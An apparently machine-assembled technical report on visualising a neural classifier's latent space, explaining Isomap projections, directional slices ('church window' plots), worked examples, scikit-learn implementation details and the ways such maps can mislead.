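# Visualising a classifier's latent space with Isomap projections and directional slices

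## Latent spaces, class regions and the two kinds of picture

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, starting with the input. The numbers that a chosen layer produces, called its activations, are the coordinates of a point in a vector space, the layer's latent space. Each input therefore has a point in this space. The later layers use only the point's coordinates to choose a class, so they divide the space into regions, each assigned to one class.

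Isomap and directional slices are two ways of drawing a latent space. Isomap lays out a sample of points in two or three dimensions. A directional slice is a flat plane through the space, coloured by the class the network predicts at each point on it. Both omit nearly all of the space, since Isomap shows only the sampled points and a slice shows only one plane.

### The classifier in two parts

Write the classifier as an encoder $h$ followed by a head $g$. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = h(x)$ with $d$ coordinates. This vector is the embedding of $x$, and the latent space is $\mathbb{R}^d$. The head consists of the layers after the chosen one. It turns $z$ into $C$ scores $g_1(z), \dots, g_C(z)$, one for each class. These scores are the logits. A last step usually converts them into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the predicted class is simply the one with the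 largest logit:

$$\hat{k}(z) = \arg\max_k \, g_k(z).$$

The class region of class $k$ is the set of latent points that the head assigns to it, $R_k = \{z : \hat{k}(z) = k\}$. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines a boundary point as one where an arbitrarily small step can change the predicted class. The two definitions agree wherever the two highest logits cross rather than only touch.

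Many of these definitions come from work on input space, where the points are images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) treats the boundary between two classes in input space as a surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The same holds in latent space when $g$ replaces the whole network, so the boundary in a 256-dimensional latent space has 255 dimensions.

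The shape of the regions depends on where one cuts the network. Researchers often cut just before the last layer, which leaves a head that does nothing but multiply and add. In *H-SPLID* (2025) the head is a single matrix, and Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, add one offset per class, so that $g_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ then lies on the flat surface

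$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot z + (b_i - b_j) = 0.$$

Each class region is what remains after a few such flat cuts, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a 256-dimensional latent space to classify galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. The final layer of the simpler of their two networks has 771 parameters: 256 weights and one offset for each of the three classes.

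Class regions are less regular in input space than in latent space. Fawzi and colleagues blended images that CaffeNet, an image classifier, had put in one class. Blends of two images stayed in the class about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not. In a latent space with a linear head, any blend of embeddings from one region stays in that region, however many are blended. The curves in the input-space boundaries come from the encoder. Cutting the network earlier leaves a head with several layers, whose boundaries can also curve.

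### Why 256 dimensions do not fit on a page

A flat plot can show only two of the 256 coordinates at a time. Plotting every pair would take 32,640 scatterplots, and none of them would show how the points lie in all the coordinates together. Mapping the class regions by evaluating the head on a grid is also infeasible, because ten values per coordinate would require $10^{256}$ evaluations.

The direct solution is to build a network whose latent space is small enough to draw. Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, do this for networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider. Their latent space has two dimensions, so they can plot the test data and shade the places where the output changes fastest, which trace the decision boundaries. But two dimensions are too few to represent the full data without distortion.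 The network has to stretch and curve the space to fit the information in, so distances on the page are misleading.

Somebody who already has a network with 256 latent dimensions has two remedies.

A projection gives every sampled point a position in two or three dimensions. The simplest projections are linear, like a shadow, while Isomap is nonlinear. Both kinds show only the sampled points and give no information about the space between them. A blank area between two clusters may represent a wide gap or a region that nobody sampled.

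A slice is a line or plane cut through the latent space. For a plane, choose a point $z_0$ and two directions $u$ and $v$, and colour the position $(a, b)$ on the page by the predicted class

$$\hat{k}(z_0 + a\,u + b\,v).$$

Every point on the plane has a colour, including points that no input maps to, and each colour shows the head's exact output, to within the grid's resolution. The slice shows nothing outside the plane, and a 256-dimensional space has 254 independent directions that lead out of it.

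### A hollow sphere, projected and sliced

If points are scattered evenly over a hollow sphere of radius 1, dropping their height coordinate projects them onto the page as a filled disc. Points near the top and bottom of the sphere land in the middle of the disc, and points near the equator land at the rim. A solid ball of the same radius also gives a filled disc of the same size.

A horizontal plane through the sphere's centre meets the shell in a ring of radius 1 with nothing inside it, so this slice shows the hollowness that the projection hid. At height 0.8 the ring's radius is only $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, and a viewer who saw only that slice would underestimate the sphere's size. At height 1.2 the plane misses the sphere, and a viewer who saw only that blank slice would conclude that there was no sphere.

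Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, use hollow spheres in three and five dimensions to make this case. In three dimensions, the two discs differ in shading, since the hollow sphere's disc is darkest at the rim and the solid ball's is darkest in the middle. This difference fades as dimensions are added. When a hollow sphere of radius 1 in 256 dimensions is projected onto two of its axes, half of its points fall within 0.0738 of the centre of the drawing. For a solid ball of the same radius, the distance is 0.0735. Both look like a tight clump, although the hollow sphere has no points near its centre.

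Laa and colleagues also applied slicing to a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained on three variables from a wine data set. The slices revealed a spherical boundary around one class that the projection had hidden. With five variables, the boundary between classes looked almost straight in the projection, but the slice showed it curving near the centre. A badly placed slice can also miss such features. *Hole or grain?* (2020) includes four-dimensional data sets with hollow regions, where one slice exposes the hollows and another shows nothing of interest.

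These statistical slices show data points, and a sampled point almost never lies exactly on a chosen plane, so the program highlights points within a distance $h$ of it. For data of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, Laa and colleagues set $h = \epsilon^{1/(p-2)}$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ by default, which gives 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.46 in five. In 256 dimensions the same rule gives 0.99, which is almost the full radius of the data and too thick for a meaningful slice. Colouring the plane by the head's prediction avoids this problem, because one can evaluate the head at any point. In the rest of this report, "slice" means a plane coloured in this way.

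The example illustrates a general rule from *Prosection views* (Furnas and Buja, 1994). Projections easily display structure of low dimension, while sections (the paper's word for slices) easily display structure of low codimension, meaning structure with only a few dimensions fewer than the space around it. A decision boundary has codimension 1. In 256 dimensions, a plane will generally meet it along a curve ($2 + 255 - 256 = 1$), which can be drawn, whereas a projection of the 255-dimensional boundary would normally cover the page. If the embeddings lie on or near a surface of two or three dimensions, a projection may be able to lay that surface out, but a plane placed at random will miss it. This is a good reason to run a slice through the embedding of an actual example.

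### Distance along a rolled-up sheet

How well a projection lays out a surface depends on which distances it tries to keep. The standard illustration is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Suppose neighbouring turns are 1 cm apart, and one point lies 3 cm from the axis and another lies directly outside it at 4 cm. The points are 1 cm apart in a straight line but about 22 cm apart along the sheet, because the path between them goes once round the roll.

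The ant's distance is the geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface on which the data lie. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, argued that only geodesic distances reflect the true layout of such a sheet. Methods that use straight-line distances treat the two marked points as near neighbours and fail to unroll the sheet. Isomap estimates geodesic distances by adding up short steps between neighbouring data points, then positions the points on the page to preserve those estimates.

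For a latent space the idea carries an assumption, namely that the embeddings do lie on or near some surface and that the sample is dense enough to trace it. It also has nothing to do with the head. Two embeddings can be close along the data surface and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. (Kuntz and colleagues use "geodesic" for something else, a shortest path under a measure of how fast the network's outputs change.)

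### Where the pictures came from

Isomap dates from 2000 and was not developed specifically for classifiers. In one of its first demonstrations, it analysed 698 images of a face, each a point in 4,096 dimensions, and recovered three coordinates that tracked left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting direction.

Directional slices grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to fool a network. In his 2016 lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow showed maps of cross-sections along adversarial and random directions and cited his work with David Warde-Farley from the same year. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) credits the two with "church windows", named for their resemblance to stained glass. A church window plot is a slice centred on one example,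 with at least one axis along a perturbation of that example. The early ones were slices of input space, such as those in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which pass through a clean image and two altered versions of it. In 2021 Ćiprijanović and colleagues drew church window plots in latent space and set them beside Isomaps of the same galaxy classifier.

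### Four questions and the picture for each

Most people look at latent spaces through projections. *LatentFlow* (2026), which covers visual tools for networks that process molecules, describes scatterplots as the dominant way to show latent spaces, with experts reading clusters, separation and density from them. Whether experts should read a scatterplot this way depends on the question they are trying to answer.

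Two classes can be close in two senses. Their embeddings may lie near each other, which a projection can suggest; in Isomap, nearness is based on estimated geodesic distance. Their class regions may also share a boundary, but only a slice can provide evidence of that, and only for the plane it covers. A class that is absent from a slice may be just outside that plane. Many of the church window plots that Ćiprijanović and colleagues made for their more robust model contain only two of the three galaxy classes.

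A projection that includes both old and new data is better than a slice for checking whether the new data fall among the old. The check involves whole populations of embeddings, and a slice through one example can show very few of them. The galaxy study used Isomaps this way to compare images with low and high noise. Overlap in the projection is still weaker evidence than distances measured in the latent space itself, because flattening can place distant points on top of one another.

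Colouring the points of a projection by whether the classifier got them right shows which parts of the sample the errors come from, but not how the head classifies the latent space around them. A slice shows how far the wrong region extends from a given example in the chosen directions. In one of their image-space slices, Ford and colleagues found that an error produced by random noise and an error produced by a deliberate attack sat in the same connected patch. They rightly limited this observation to the slice they had drawn.

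The last question is how far an example is from another class. A projection is nearly useless for this because it doesn't show the class boundary. A slice does, so the viewer can measure the distance to it, but only along directions within the plane. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) distinguishes the smallest change in any direction that reaches the boundary from the smallest change within a chosen set of directions. Restricting the directions can increase this distance but never reduce it, so the distance measured on a slice is an upper limit on the true one.

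The gap can be large. With a linear head, the distance from an embedding $z$ in region $i$ to the flat boundary with class $j$ is

$$\frac{g_i(z) - g_j(z)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert},$$

and the smallest of these values over all other classes is the exact distance to the nearest one. A line that leaves $z$ at 60 degrees to the shortest route has to go twice as far to reach the same boundary. A line in a random direction in 256 dimensions will usually be almost perpendicular to the shortest route, and has to go something like sixteen times as far, if it is heading towards the boundary at all. Anyone with a linear head who wants only this number should compute it from the formula and skip the drawing.

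## Preparing the embeddings and computing an Isomap

Isomap's only input from the classifier is a table of distances between sampled embeddings. Much of the projection therefore depends on the layer, vector form, distance measure and sample chosen before the algorithm runs.

### Choosing the layer

The penultimate layer is the natural choice for claims about the classifier's decisions, because only a linear head follows it and training pushes the embeddings of different classes apart there. Earlier layers keep more of the variation within a class, such as pose or background, and their classes usually overlap more. Overlap in a projection of an early layer does not mean that the classifier performs badly, since later layers may still separate the classes.

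Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2020), in *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs*, illustrated this with a toy experiment. They took 20 images in four classes from the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, and ran them through ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They joined each image to its five nearest neighbours in three spaces: the raw pixels (3,072 dimensions), a middle layer (32,768) and the penultimate layer (512). More similar images got heavier edges. Their score, label variation, is the total weight of edges between images of different classes. A lower score means better-separated classes, and the penultimate layer had the lowest.

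The sample was tiny and came from images that the network had already learned to classify. Each class had only five images, so at least one of an image's five neighbours had to belong to another class, however good the layer was. The experiment illustrates the effect, but can't establish its size on new images.

Layers with more dimensions can also make distances less informative. If the coordinates were independent draws from a normal distribution, distances between points would typically vary by about 4% around their average in 256 dimensions and by 0.4% in 32,768, so a point's nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than any other point. Real activations are correlated, which lessens the effect. Lassance and colleagues still warn that it weakens both of their similarity measures, and they rescaled their graphs to reduce it.

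Convolutional layers produce a grid of activations across the image, which can be either flattened or averaged into one vector. Flattening keeps the positions, so shifting a galaxy by a few pixels can move its embedding far away. Averaging removes most of this effect, along with any information about where things are in the image.

### Activation functions, lengths and angles

Many networks follow a layer with a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -5)$ are 4 apart before the ReLU, but both become $(2, 0)$ after it. If the later layers receive only the values after the ReLU, this distance has no effect on the predicted class, but a picture made from the values before the ReLU can still show it. Cutting the network before the ReLU also makes the ReLU part of the head, so the class regions no longer have to be convex.

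Some people divide each embedding by its length, which places all of them on a sphere of radius 1. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ are 9 apart before this step and coincide after it, while $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ stay 1.41 apart. With a linear head, making an embedding ten times longer multiplies each $w_k \cdot z$ by ten but does not change the offsets $b_k$. If the offsets are small, the predicted class usually stays the same and the gap between the top two logits grows about tenfold, so length mostly reflects confidence. Normalising therefore hides any streak from weak to strong examples that a class may form in the raw projection.

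Cosine distance, which is $1 - \cos\theta$ for two vectors at an angle $\theta$, also ignores length. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

so Euclidean distance between normalised vectors and cosine distance pick the same nearest neighbours. They are not interchangeable in Isomap, though, because Isomap adds up steps. Take two embeddings at right angles, with others spaced one degree apart along the arc between them. The 90 Euclidean steps add up to 1.571, which is the length of the arc. The 90 cosine distances add up to only 0.014, although the cosine distance between the two end points is 1. With twice as many points on the arc the cosine total would halve again, so it measures how densely someone sampled the arc and says almost nothing about its length.

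Anyone who wants a map of angles should normalise the vectors and then use Euclidean distance. It is easy to use cosine distance by mistake, because scikit-learn's *Isomap*, a widely used Python implementation, accepts it as an option. Lassance and colleagues used cosine similarity for non-negative activations without this problem, because they only ranked and weighted neighbours with it and never summed it along a path.

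### How many points, and which labels

Isomap needs enough points for the steps between neighbours to follow the surface. In *Error Metrics for Learning Reliable Manifolds from Streaming Data*, Schoeneman, Mahapatra and colleagues (2016) looked for the sample size beyond which more data stops helping. They ran Isomap on increasingly large samples from a Swiss roll whose flat layout they knew, then shifted, rotated and rescaled each map to fit that layout as closely as possible and measured the remaining error. Averaged over ten runs, the error fell steeply and levelled off at about 1,500 points.

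Their second method doesn't require the true layout, which is unknown for a latent space. It maps two different samples that share a set of reference points, then compares the positions of those points in the two maps. On images of single handwritten digits and on a collection of photographs, the disagreement between the maps levelled off once each sample reached about 2,000 to 2,500 points. The same test works on embeddings and requires only a second run of Isomap.

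These numbers come from experiments that each covered one digit, so a network with ten classes on ten separate surfaces may need that many points for each class. The dimension of the surface matters even more. Schoeneman and colleagues estimate, by an informal argument, that the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ points on a $d$-dimensional surface. Halving the error then takes twice as many points if $d = 2$ and 32 times as many if $d = 10$.

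The balance between classes also changes the map. The main axes follow the directions of greatest spread among the sampled points, so if one class has 90% of the points, the axes mostly show variation within that class, and small classes may be squashed together. Sampling the same number of points from each class avoids this, but it makes rare confusions look as common as frequent ones. If the claim is about new images, the embeddings should come from images that the network did not see in training.

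Labels affect only the colours of the map. scikit-learn's fitting function accepts labels as an argument but ignores them. Suppose a galaxy classifier misclassifies 20 of 100 spirals as elliptical. Colouring the map by true class may show 20 spiral points among the ellipticals, but colouring it by predicted class gives those points the elliptical colour and hides the overlap. With a linear head, the predicted classes always occupy separate convex regions of the latent space, even if the classifier is wrong half the time. Clean clusters of predicted labels are therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and the map is hard to judge if its caption omits which labels were used.

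### Steps 1 and 2: the graph and its shortest paths

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the sampled embeddings. Isomap first builds a neighbourhood graph using one of two rules. The $K$ rule joins two points if either is among the $K$ nearest neighbours of the other, so a point in a crowded area can have more than $K$ edges. The radius rule joins two points if they are closer than a fixed distance $\epsilon$. Under both rules, the length of an edge is the distance $\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$ between its endpoints.

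Tenenbaum and colleagues found $K$ easier to set than the radius $\epsilon$ because it doesn't depend on the scale of the data. But $K$ can mislead when some parts of the data have more dimensions than others, so they used $\epsilon = 4.2$ on 1,000 handwritten "2"s. The resulting map had a main mass with several tendrils, each a series of 2s in which an extra stroke gets steadily larger.

A value of $K$ that suits one sample size may not suit another, so a $K$ tuned on 1,000 embeddings should be tuned again for 50,000. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components and Applications in Data Science* (2017) proves that joining randomly scattered points to a fixed number of nearest neighbours leaves many separate pieces. In a large sample, the points in a few small groups will by chance lie closer to each other than to the rest, so all their edges stay inside the group. The convergence proof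 for Isomap avoids this by letting $K$ grow in proportion to the density of the points.

The second step estimates the geodesic distance between every pair of points by the shortest path in the graph. The simplest method starts with a table $D$ that holds the edge lengths, zeros on the diagonal, and infinity wherever two points have no edge. Then it takes each point $k$ in turn and checks whether going through $k$ shortens any route:

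$$D_{ij} \leftarrow \min\{D_{ij},\; D_{ik} + D_{kj}\}.$$

After it has gone through all $N$ points, $D$ contains the shortest-path distances.

### Step 3: from distances to positions

The last step, classical multidimensional scaling, looks for positions on the page whose straight-line distances match $D$. Let $S$ be the table of squared distances, $S_{ij} = D_{ij}^2$, and let $H$ be the centring matrix, which has $1 - 1/N$ on the diagonal and $-1/N$ everywhere else. Isomap computes

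$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, H S H.$$

Multiplying by $H$ on both sides subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean and adds back the overall mean:

$$B_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{ij} - \bar S_i - \bar S_j + \bar S\right).$$

Here $\bar S_i$ is the mean of row $i$, which equals the mean of column $i$ because $S$ is symmetric, and $\bar S$ is the mean of the whole table.

If $D$ holds the straight-line distances between points $y_1, \dots, y_N$ whose average is zero, then $S_{ij} = \lVert y_i \rVert^2 + \lVert y_j \rVert^2 - 2\,y_i \cdot y_j$. Centring cancels the squared lengths, and the factor $-\tfrac12$ leaves $B_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$. These inner products determine the positions of the points up to rotation and reflection.

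To recover the positions, Isomap finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of $B$ and the matching eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each of length 1. For a map in $d$ dimensions it keeps the top $d$ and places point $i$ at

$$y_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_{1,i},\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_{d,i}\right).$$

As long as the top $d$ eigenvalues are positive, no other $d$-dimensional layout has inner products closer to $B$ in total squared error. Isomap computes this layout directly, without a random start, so the same distances always give the same map, except that two runs may differ by a flip. If $v$ is an eigenvector then so is $-v$, so left and right on an Isomap are arbitrary.

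### Three points by hand

Take the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with $\epsilon = 1.2$. The first and second points are 1 apart, as are the second and third, so the graph has both of those edges. The first and third are $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart, which exceeds the radius. The shortest path between them goes through the middle point and has length 2. This gives

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

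The row means of $S$ are $\tfrac53$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac53$, and the overall mean is $\tfrac43$. The top left entry of $B$ is $-\tfrac12\left(0 - \tfrac53 - \tfrac53 + \tfrac43\right) = 1$, and the top right one is $-\tfrac12\left(4 - \tfrac53 - \tfrac53 + \tfrac43\right) = -1$. The full table is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector $(-1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$. Multiplying the eigenvector by $\sqrt2$, the square root of the eigenvalue, puts the three points at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ on a line. This is the same layout we would get by straightening a bent wire that runs through the points.

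The result depends on the radius $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon = 1.5$, all three points are neighbours, the eigenvalues are 1, $\tfrac13$ and 0, and the map reproduces the original right-angled triangle. When $\epsilon = 0.9$, the graph has no edges.

Adding the fourth corner of the square, $(0,1)$, and returning to $\epsilon = 1.2$ puts adjacent corners at graph distance 1 and opposite corners at graph distance 2. No flat drawing can have these distances. A corner at distance 1 from two points that are 2 apart must lie halfway between them, so the other two corners would coincide, but they should also be 2 apart. The eigenvalues of $B$ are 2, 2, 0 and $-1$, and the negative one reflects this contradiction. Isomap drops it and draws a square with the correct diagonals, 2, but with sides of 1.41 instead of 1. scikit-learn's reconstruction error measures what such a map leaves out of $B$. It is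 0 for the three points on a line and 0.25 for the square.

### The original demonstrations

Tenenbaum and colleagues mapped 698 face images with $K = 6$. They knew the pose and lighting of every image, so they could check the map's axes against the true values. The correlations were 0.99 for left-right pose, 0.90 for up-down pose and 0.92 for lighting direction. They also used Isomap to unroll the Swiss roll, with 1,000 points and $K = 7$.

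They also estimated how many dimensions each map needed, using the residual variance $1 - R^2$, where $R$ is the correlation between the graph distances and the distances on the map. On the Swiss roll, the residual variance stopped falling at two dimensions, which is the correct number. Linear methods tended to overestimate it.

The demonstrations show that Isomap works when the data suit it. The faces were computer renderings in which exactly three things varied, and according to the paper, its data sets were picked for their visual appeal. The data were also raw images or simulated points. A classifier's embeddings are a less favourable case because training has pulled them into groups.

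### What the guarantee promises

Tenenbaum and colleagues proved that Isomap converges to the true layout as the data grow, for surfaces whose intrinsic geometry is that of a convex region of Euclidean space. This means that the surface can be flattened without stretching, as a rolled sheet of paper can but a hemisphere can't, and that the flattened shape is convex. A sheet with a hole fails the second condition because the shortest paths between some points have to go round the hole. Isomap can still be used on hemispheres and sheets with holes, but there is no guarantee that the distances will be right.

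The core of the proof concerns the graph. Write $d_M$ for the true geodesic distance and $d_G$ for the shortest path. For any small tolerances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$,

$$(1 - \lambda_1)\, d_M(i,j) \;\le\; d_G(i,j) \;\le\; (1 + \lambda_2)\, d_M(i,j)$$

holds for all pairs of points at once, with probability at least $1 - \mu$, if the sample is dense enough and the radius is small enough. The radius has two limits:

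$$\epsilon \le \frac{2}{\pi}\, r_0 \sqrt{24 \lambda_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon < s_0.$$

Here $r_0$ is the radius of the surface's tightest curve, and $s_0$ is roughly the smallest gap between parts of the surface that are far apart along it. The first limit stops edges from cutting across bends too much, and the second prevents short circuits.

A Swiss roll might have a tightest turn with a radius of 3 cm and turns that are 1 cm apart. If the allowed error is 5% in either direction, the radius permits steps of up to 2.1 cm, but the gap between turns requires steps shorter than 1 cm.

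The required density is

$$\alpha > \frac{\log\!\left(V / \mu\,\eta_d (\lambda_2 \epsilon / 16)^d\right)}{\eta_d (\lambda_2 \epsilon / 8)^d},$$

where $V$ is the area of the surface, or its volume if $d > 2$, and $\eta_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. For a sheet of 50 by 10 cm, with $\epsilon = 0.9$ cm and 95% probability, the formula asks for about 200,000 points per square centimetre, or 100 million points in all. Yet 1,000 points were enough to unroll the sheet in the demonstration. The bound covers the worst case, and it is useless for choosing a sample size. It does explain which features of the data make Isomap's task harder: tight curves, narrow gaps and many dimensions.

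Nobody can directly check Isomap's conditions for a latent space. There is no general reason for a network's embeddings to lie on a surface that flattens without stretching, and if the classes form separate groups, the embeddings don't lie on one connected surface.

### Surfaces that stretch

A variant relaxes the flatness condition. de Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, consider surfaces made by stretching a flat region by different amounts in different places, but equally in all directions at each place. Maps of the Earth in the Mercator projection have this property. Conformal Isomap corrects for the stretching by dividing the length of each edge by the local spacing of the points:

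$$\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert}{\sqrt{m_i\, m_j}},$$

where $m_i$ is the mean distance from point $i$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours. Where the surface has stretched, the points are further apart, and the division shrinks the edges back.

Conformal Isomap works only if the points were evenly spread before the stretching. De Silva and Tenenbaum scattered 2,000 points evenly over a disc and mapped the disc onto a fishbowl, a sphere with an opening. Conformal Isomap recovered the disc, but ordinary Isomap did not. When they spread the points evenly over the fishbowl, conformal Isomap failed as well.

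This method may not suit embeddings. Their spacing depends on how many images of each kind were collected and how tightly training packed them, but the formula treats all variation in spacing as stretching. It would therefore enlarge compact, heavily sampled classes on the map and shrink sparse ones. De Silva and Tenenbaum also prefer the ordinary method where the ordinary flatness condition holds, because it estimates only one quantity from the data instead of two.

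### Cost and landmarks

The number of points, $N$, limits Isomap far more than the number of latent dimensions, $D$, which affects only the time needed to find neighbours. According to scikit-learn's user guide (*manifold.rst*), finding each point's $K$ nearest neighbours takes time proportional to about $D \log(K)\, N \log N$. Computing the shortest paths takes about $N^2 (K + \log N)$ with Dijkstra's algorithm, which exploits the sparseness of the graph, or $N^3$ with the simple method of checking every detour. Computing the $d$ eigenvectors used for the projection takes about $d N^2$.

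Memory is often the first limit on the number of embeddings. At eight bytes per number, the table of pairwise distances takes 50 MB for 2,500 embeddings and 20 GB for 50,000, and the computation may need more than one copy.

Landmark Isomap avoids the full table. It picks a small number $n$ of the points as landmarks and computes only the distances from every point to each landmark. With 200 landmarks and 50,000 embeddings that is 80 MB. Classical scaling places the landmarks, and each remaining point then gets its position from its distances to them, much as a satellite receiver finds its location. Write $\delta_i$ for the graph distance from a point to landmark $i$. The point's coordinate on axis $p$ is

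$$y_p = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\lambda_p}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{p,i}\left(\bar S_i - \delta_i^2\right),$$

with $\lambda_p$, $v_p$ and $\bar S_i$ taken from the scaling of the landmarks.

A map in $d$ dimensions needs at least $d + 1$ landmarks, and they must not all lie close to one line or plane. On a Swiss roll of 2,000 points with $K = 8$, de Silva and Tenenbaum got nearly the same map from 20, 10 and even 4 randomly chosen landmarks as from the full method. Three landmarks chosen to lie almost in a line gave a skewed map. A few landmarks were enough because the roll is a single smooth sheet. For a classifier, taking some landmarks from every class seems prudent, since a random draw can miss a rare class. The parameter list for scikit-learn's Isomap has no landmark option, so its users need another implementation or a smaller sample.

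### Adding new points to a finished map

The landmark formula also places points that arrive later, with the original sample as the landmarks. Take the line made from $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and add $(1,2)$. Its only neighbour within 1.2 is $(1,1)$, at distance 1, so its graph distances to the three old points are 3, 2 and 1. The formula gives

$$y = \tfrac14\left[-\left(\tfrac53 - 9\right) + \left(\tfrac53 - 1\right)\right] = 2,$$

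which continues the line $-1, 0, 1$ just as it should.

scikit-learn's `transform` function works this way. It links each new point to its nearest neighbours in the original sample, adds the known distances from there, and projects the result onto the existing axes. The old points stay where they were, and new points never serve as stepping stones for each other. In landmark Isomap, by contrast, every point can lie on a path. Schoeneman and colleagues tested a similar method on 10,000 points from a Swiss roll. Once the original sample was past the levelling-off point, the new points landed about as accurately as the old ones.

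Those new points came from the same sheet as the old ones. A point from somewhere else can be indistinguishable from the old points on the map. In the three-point line example, using $K = 1$ produces the same graph. A new point at $(1, -10)$ is nearest to $(1, 0)$, at distance 10, and its graph distances to the three old points are 11, 10 and 11. The two outer terms in the formula cancel, so the new point lands at 0, exactly on top of $(1, 0)$, although it is 10 units away.

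An Isomap fitted only to normal images can hide how far noisy or unusual images lie from them. Fitting one map to both groups is safer because the unusual points then help determine the axes. If the map already exists, the distance from each new embedding to its nearest original embedding should be reported alongside it.

### When the graph falls into pieces

If the graph has separate pieces, no path connects them, so the distances between points in different pieces are infinite. Tenenbaum and colleagues treated the few points outside the main piece as outliers and deleted them. This is reasonable for stray points, but in a latent space a separate piece may be a whole class, and deleting it would remove part of what the picture was meant to show.

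scikit-learn keeps all the points and repairs the graph. In release 1.7.2, scikit-learn's *_isomap.py* counts the pieces, and if it finds more than one it issues a warning that recommends more neighbours. It then calls a repair routine. The version of that routine in release 1.8.0, in scikit-learn's *graph.py*, goes through every pair of pieces, finds the two closest points between them, and joins those two with an edge of the corresponding length. A comment in the code calls this "a hacky way" to get a connected graph. Three pieces receive three new edges and ten pieces receive 45. How far apart two classes appear on the map can then depend on a single pair of embeddings.

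The repair requires the distances between all pairs of points, so it fails with an error when given a precomputed sparse graph, which lacks most of them.

The default of five neighbours in scikit-learn is lower than the six and seven used in the original demonstrations, and on well-separated classes it can easily leave the neighbourhood graph in several pieces. The reference page for Isomap doesn't mention that scikit-learn joins these pieces, so a user who has switched off warnings will see an ordinary-looking map. One line of code can count the pieces before fitting, and the count belongs in the caption along with $K$. Fitting Isomap to two small clusters placed far apart will show whether the installed version still gives the warning.

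## Where an Isomap misleads and how to test it

Isomap can run without an error and still produce a misleading map. Short circuits and separated classes can lead to wrong or missing edges in the neighbourhood graph, which make the distances wrong. Even correct distances may not fit in two dimensions, for example when the data contain loops or equidistant classes.

### Short circuits

A short circuit is a graph edge that connects parts of the data that are far apart along the surface. For example, the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ can represent a bent wire. With $\epsilon = 1.2$, Isomap straightens the wire and places its ends 2 apart. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1.5 creates a short circuit by adding an edge of length 1.41 between the ends, which restores the bend.

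One bad edge does more damage in a larger sample because many shortest paths run through it. Suppose 101 points, numbered 0 to 100, lie one unit apart along a wire, and noise puts points 25 and 75 within one unit of each other. A single edge between them shortens 2,200 of the 5,050 pairwise distances. The distance between the ends of the wire falls from 100 to 51.

In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, a comment in *Science*, Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) showed that a little noise is enough to cause short circuits. They took the 1,000-point Swiss roll from the original Isomap paper and added noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the data's smallest dimension. Setting $\epsilon = 5$ had unrolled the clean data, but with the noise it produced a map with gross folds, where distant parts of the sheet overlapped. A smaller neighbourhood can avoid short circuits but may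 break the surface into pieces. They argued that choosing a value in between requires knowledge of the surface's shape, which the user lacks. Researchers who flattened maps of the brain's cortex with similar methods had to check the connections by hand.

In the same issue, Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the noisy roll unrolls correctly if $\epsilon$ is between 4.3 and 4.6. They also described how to find such values without knowing the surface. For each $\epsilon$, the user plots the residual variance, which measures how badly the map fits the graph distances, and the share of points outside the largest connected piece. On the noisy roll, the residual variance was 0.25 at $\epsilon = 5$ but at most 0.01 for $\epsilon$ between 3.5 and 4.6.

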